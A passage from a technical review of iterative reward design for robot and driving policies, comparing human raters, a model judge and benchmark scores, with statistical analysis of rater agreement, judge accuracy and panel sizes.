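| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The 11-point gap between REvolve and the human driver is too small to be meaningful, since a single vote between two equally rated competitors changes the gap between them by 32 points. By a rough calculation, the rating of an evenly matched policy fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 50 points no matter how many votes are collected, so even REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka in driving is weak evidence by itself. REvolve's higher ranking is more convincing because it led the other automated methods on all three tasks, though each result rests on only two random seeds.

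The driving comparison also nearly provides the control missing from Eureka's tests. Hazra and colleagues tuned the weights of the expert's driving reward with an exhaustive grid search, and the policy trained on it still came last. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the grid and how they chose the winning weights.

In both searches, the version with human judges beat its Auto version both with the new evaluators and on the hand-written score, which only the Auto versions had used for selection. This is good evidence that the human judges contributed more than their own quirks. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from selection and how much from feedback, because the human versions changed both.

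New evaluators can reveal that a search has fitted the tastes of its ten judges, but they share any blind spot that comes from watching short videos. Suppose that the policies' real quality, the error all raters share, and the error specific to the search's judges each have a standard deviation of 0.10. The policy those judges rate best of 16 would then lead the average by 0.31 in their ratings, by 0.20 in a large new panel's ratings, and by 0.10 in real quality. Rare failures are one source of shared error. If a car crashes once every ten minutes, a 35-second clip has about a 6% chance of showing a crash.

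Hazra and colleagues also trained new driving policies on the winning reward in two unfamiliar environments. In the one with heavier traffic, episodes lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all 1,000. A collision or speeding ends an episode. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision system sometimes misses oncoming cars, which would be a fault in the learner, not the reward. But the hand-written score was only slightly lower for this policy (0.68) than for the human driver (0.75), even though anyone watching whole episodes would have noticed the difference.

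### Replacing F with a model's opinion

Unsupervised searches use a model to make the selection. RDA's vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks and scores frames from each policy's video on every subtask, and the average score replaces F. Between rounds, the search can revise the subtasks as well as the reward. Revising the subtasks changes what the score measures, so a higher score in a later round doesn't always mean a better policy.

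The method for the racing game Gran Turismo relies on comparisons instead. A vision-language model describes clips of two trained agents, and a language model reads the descriptions and picks the better agent. A Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo ratings, turns these choices into a ranking, and a person comments on the winner. The method also uses the choices to filter new rewards, training agents only on those that agree best with earlier preferences. A mistake in the descriptions can therefore affect which rewards are used for training.

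F can sometimes compensate for a wrong task description, and both methods lack that safeguard. Eureka's metric for opening a door would have overridden a task description that asked for the door to be closed, but a model that judges by the description would select policies that close it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that some task descriptions in its own experiments were inaccurate. In those experiments, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards and also judged the videos for RDA, so one misreading of a description could affect both the rewards and the judgments.

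That paper's version of RDA shows the judge 20 evenly spaced frames. In a 1,000-step episode, this is one frame every 50 steps, so a stumble or a hard push can easily fall between two frames.

### How accurate the judges are

The rating study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides the best evidence on accuracy. The table compares the two raters' completion ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, with the benchmark score of the same episodes.

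| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

A low correlation can mean that the metric is poor or that the judge can't see what matters. The averages suggest a different explanation for each of the two lowest correlations. On Assistax, people rated the clips well above the benchmark score. The robot arm reaches the patient and holds a plausible pose, but the camera is often too far away to show whether the tool touches its target or how hard it presses. On HumanoidBench, people rated the clips far below the score, because the reference reward gives credit for upright forward movement that they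 didn't regard as walking or crawling.

The HumanoidBench correlation is also low because ratings that barely vary can't correlate strongly with anything. The average rating was 0.10, so most clips must have been at or near the bottom of the scale. The ratings there differ from the metric mainly in the level of performance they indicate, which a correlation doesn't measure.

A designer can test these explanations by adding the contact force or the speed to the video and having new raters score the same clips. If their ratings move towards the metric, the first raters lacked information. If the ratings don't change, the metric is most likely at fault, and scoring a scripted policy that obviously fails the task can show whether it is. BIRD's backward-hopping humanoid was a test of this kind, and the metric failed it. Agreement between raters is a weaker check, since a bad camera angle will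 mislead all of them in the same way.

### Disagreement between raters

On the clips that both people rated, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The paper concludes that people agree less about naturalness. That is plausible, but the correlations come from only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, and their rough 95% intervals overlap (0.6 to 0.9 for completion, 0.1 to 0.8 for naturalness).

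By other measures from the same clips, the two raters agreed more on naturalness than on completion. They gave the same score to 53% of the clips for naturalness and 42% for completion, and their scores differed by an average of 0.49 steps on the five-point scale for naturalness and 0.58 for completion. The naturalness scores probably varied less, which lowers a correlation even when raters are close together. Raters were also less consistent on naturalness when they saw a clip a second time without warning, with a correlation of 0.71 between their two ratings, compared with 0.91 for completion. So part of the disagreement between the two raters may be noise rather than a difference in taste.

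Asking raters how sure they are seems to help only a little. High-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 for medium confidence and 0.27 for low confidence. The intervals overlap, but these results don't support the common practice of rechecking only the least confident cases.

### Where the model judge falls short

The study also had Claude Opus 5 rate completion. Human ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy scored low, in the middle or high. The model's ratings were about as far from the benchmark as the human ratings for low-scoring policies and slightly closer for middle-scoring ones. For high-scoring policies, the model's average deviation nearly doubled, to about 0.42.

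This figure depends on the benchmark being correct, and in principle the model could have been right instead. But human ratings stayed much closer to the benchmark on high-scoring policies, so the model is more likely to be wrong. Its error must be mostly underrating, because a policy that already scores high leaves little room for a higher rating.

The paper infers that the ranking signal weakens as policies improve, which could limit how good an unsupervised search can get. The deviation alone doesn't establish this, because a model that rated every good policy 0.4 too low would still rank the good ones correctly among themselves, although it might confuse them with middling ones. Measuring the rank correlation within the high-scoring group would test the inference directly.

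Asking the model several times is unlikely to help if it makes the same mistake each time. Repeated judging was one of the 30 design choices the paper tested, and it brought no clear benefit. The model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered the problem only when people looked at the videos. A model judge should be able to mark a clip as impossible to judge, as the human raters did 13 times.

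### Putting naturalness into the search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends making naturalness part of the objective or the feedback. Adding it to the feedback takes less work, as Eureka's experiment with four comments shows, but the search can then still select an unnatural policy with a high F.

Adding naturalness to the objective means rating every candidate, and the noise in the ratings matters more because the search will favour policies that suited one rater's taste. Averaging over k raters reduces it. If two raters have a correlation of r, the averages of two panels of k raters should have a correlation of about

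$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.54 between raters, using four raters per clip raises the reliability of their average rating to 0.82, about the level that single raters reached for completion. At a minute per rating, four raters can score 40 policies in under three hours of total rating time, which is practical for one engineer working on one task. The BIRD benchmark included about 1,500 searches, most of them with 40 policies, and rating them all would take roughly 4,000 hours. Researchers will therefore keep using automatic scores or model judges for large comparisons.

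People can apparently be trusted to reject flailing, even if they can't reliably rank several acceptable ways of opening a drawer. A veto requires less agreement among raters than a ranking does. The raters were highly confident in all their naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, nearly all of which were the lowest possible, but in only 60% of their ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax.

### Giving judges the measurements

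The paper also proposes giving model judges the quantities used to determine success, such as velocity when the task is about speed. This adds almost no computation, because the simulator already calculates them, and it should reduce disagreement about facts. The experiments with ERA-U, whose judge has such information, don't isolate how much the information helps.

If a designer knows that force matters and the safety limit is clear, putting that limit into F is better than relying on a judge, because a program checks every step consistently. A judge is more useful when the right balance depends on the situation, as when a car brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian. Neither approach helps with a quantity that nobody thought to record. If a judge is there to check the metric, the designer should also withhold the benchmark score from the judge, who may otherwise just repeat it.

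### Keeping raters for the end

REvolve's final evaluation shows that it is practical to keep some raters out of the search, but the panel must be large enough. If 65% of people prefer the new policy, a panel of 20 people with one vote each has only about a 25% chance of showing a statistically significant preference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 85 votes. If the claim is about a reward, the designer should spread those votes over policies from several training runs, so that one run that happened to produce a good gait doesn't decide the result.

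Disagreement among raters is less harmful after the search than during it. It makes the estimate noisier, but the search can no longer exploit one person's taste. The panel should also rate how well the behavior meets the written task, because raters going by general preference could penalize a fast but awkward runner for doing what the designer asked. If the panel's ratings lead to another round of search, the next reward needs a new panel.
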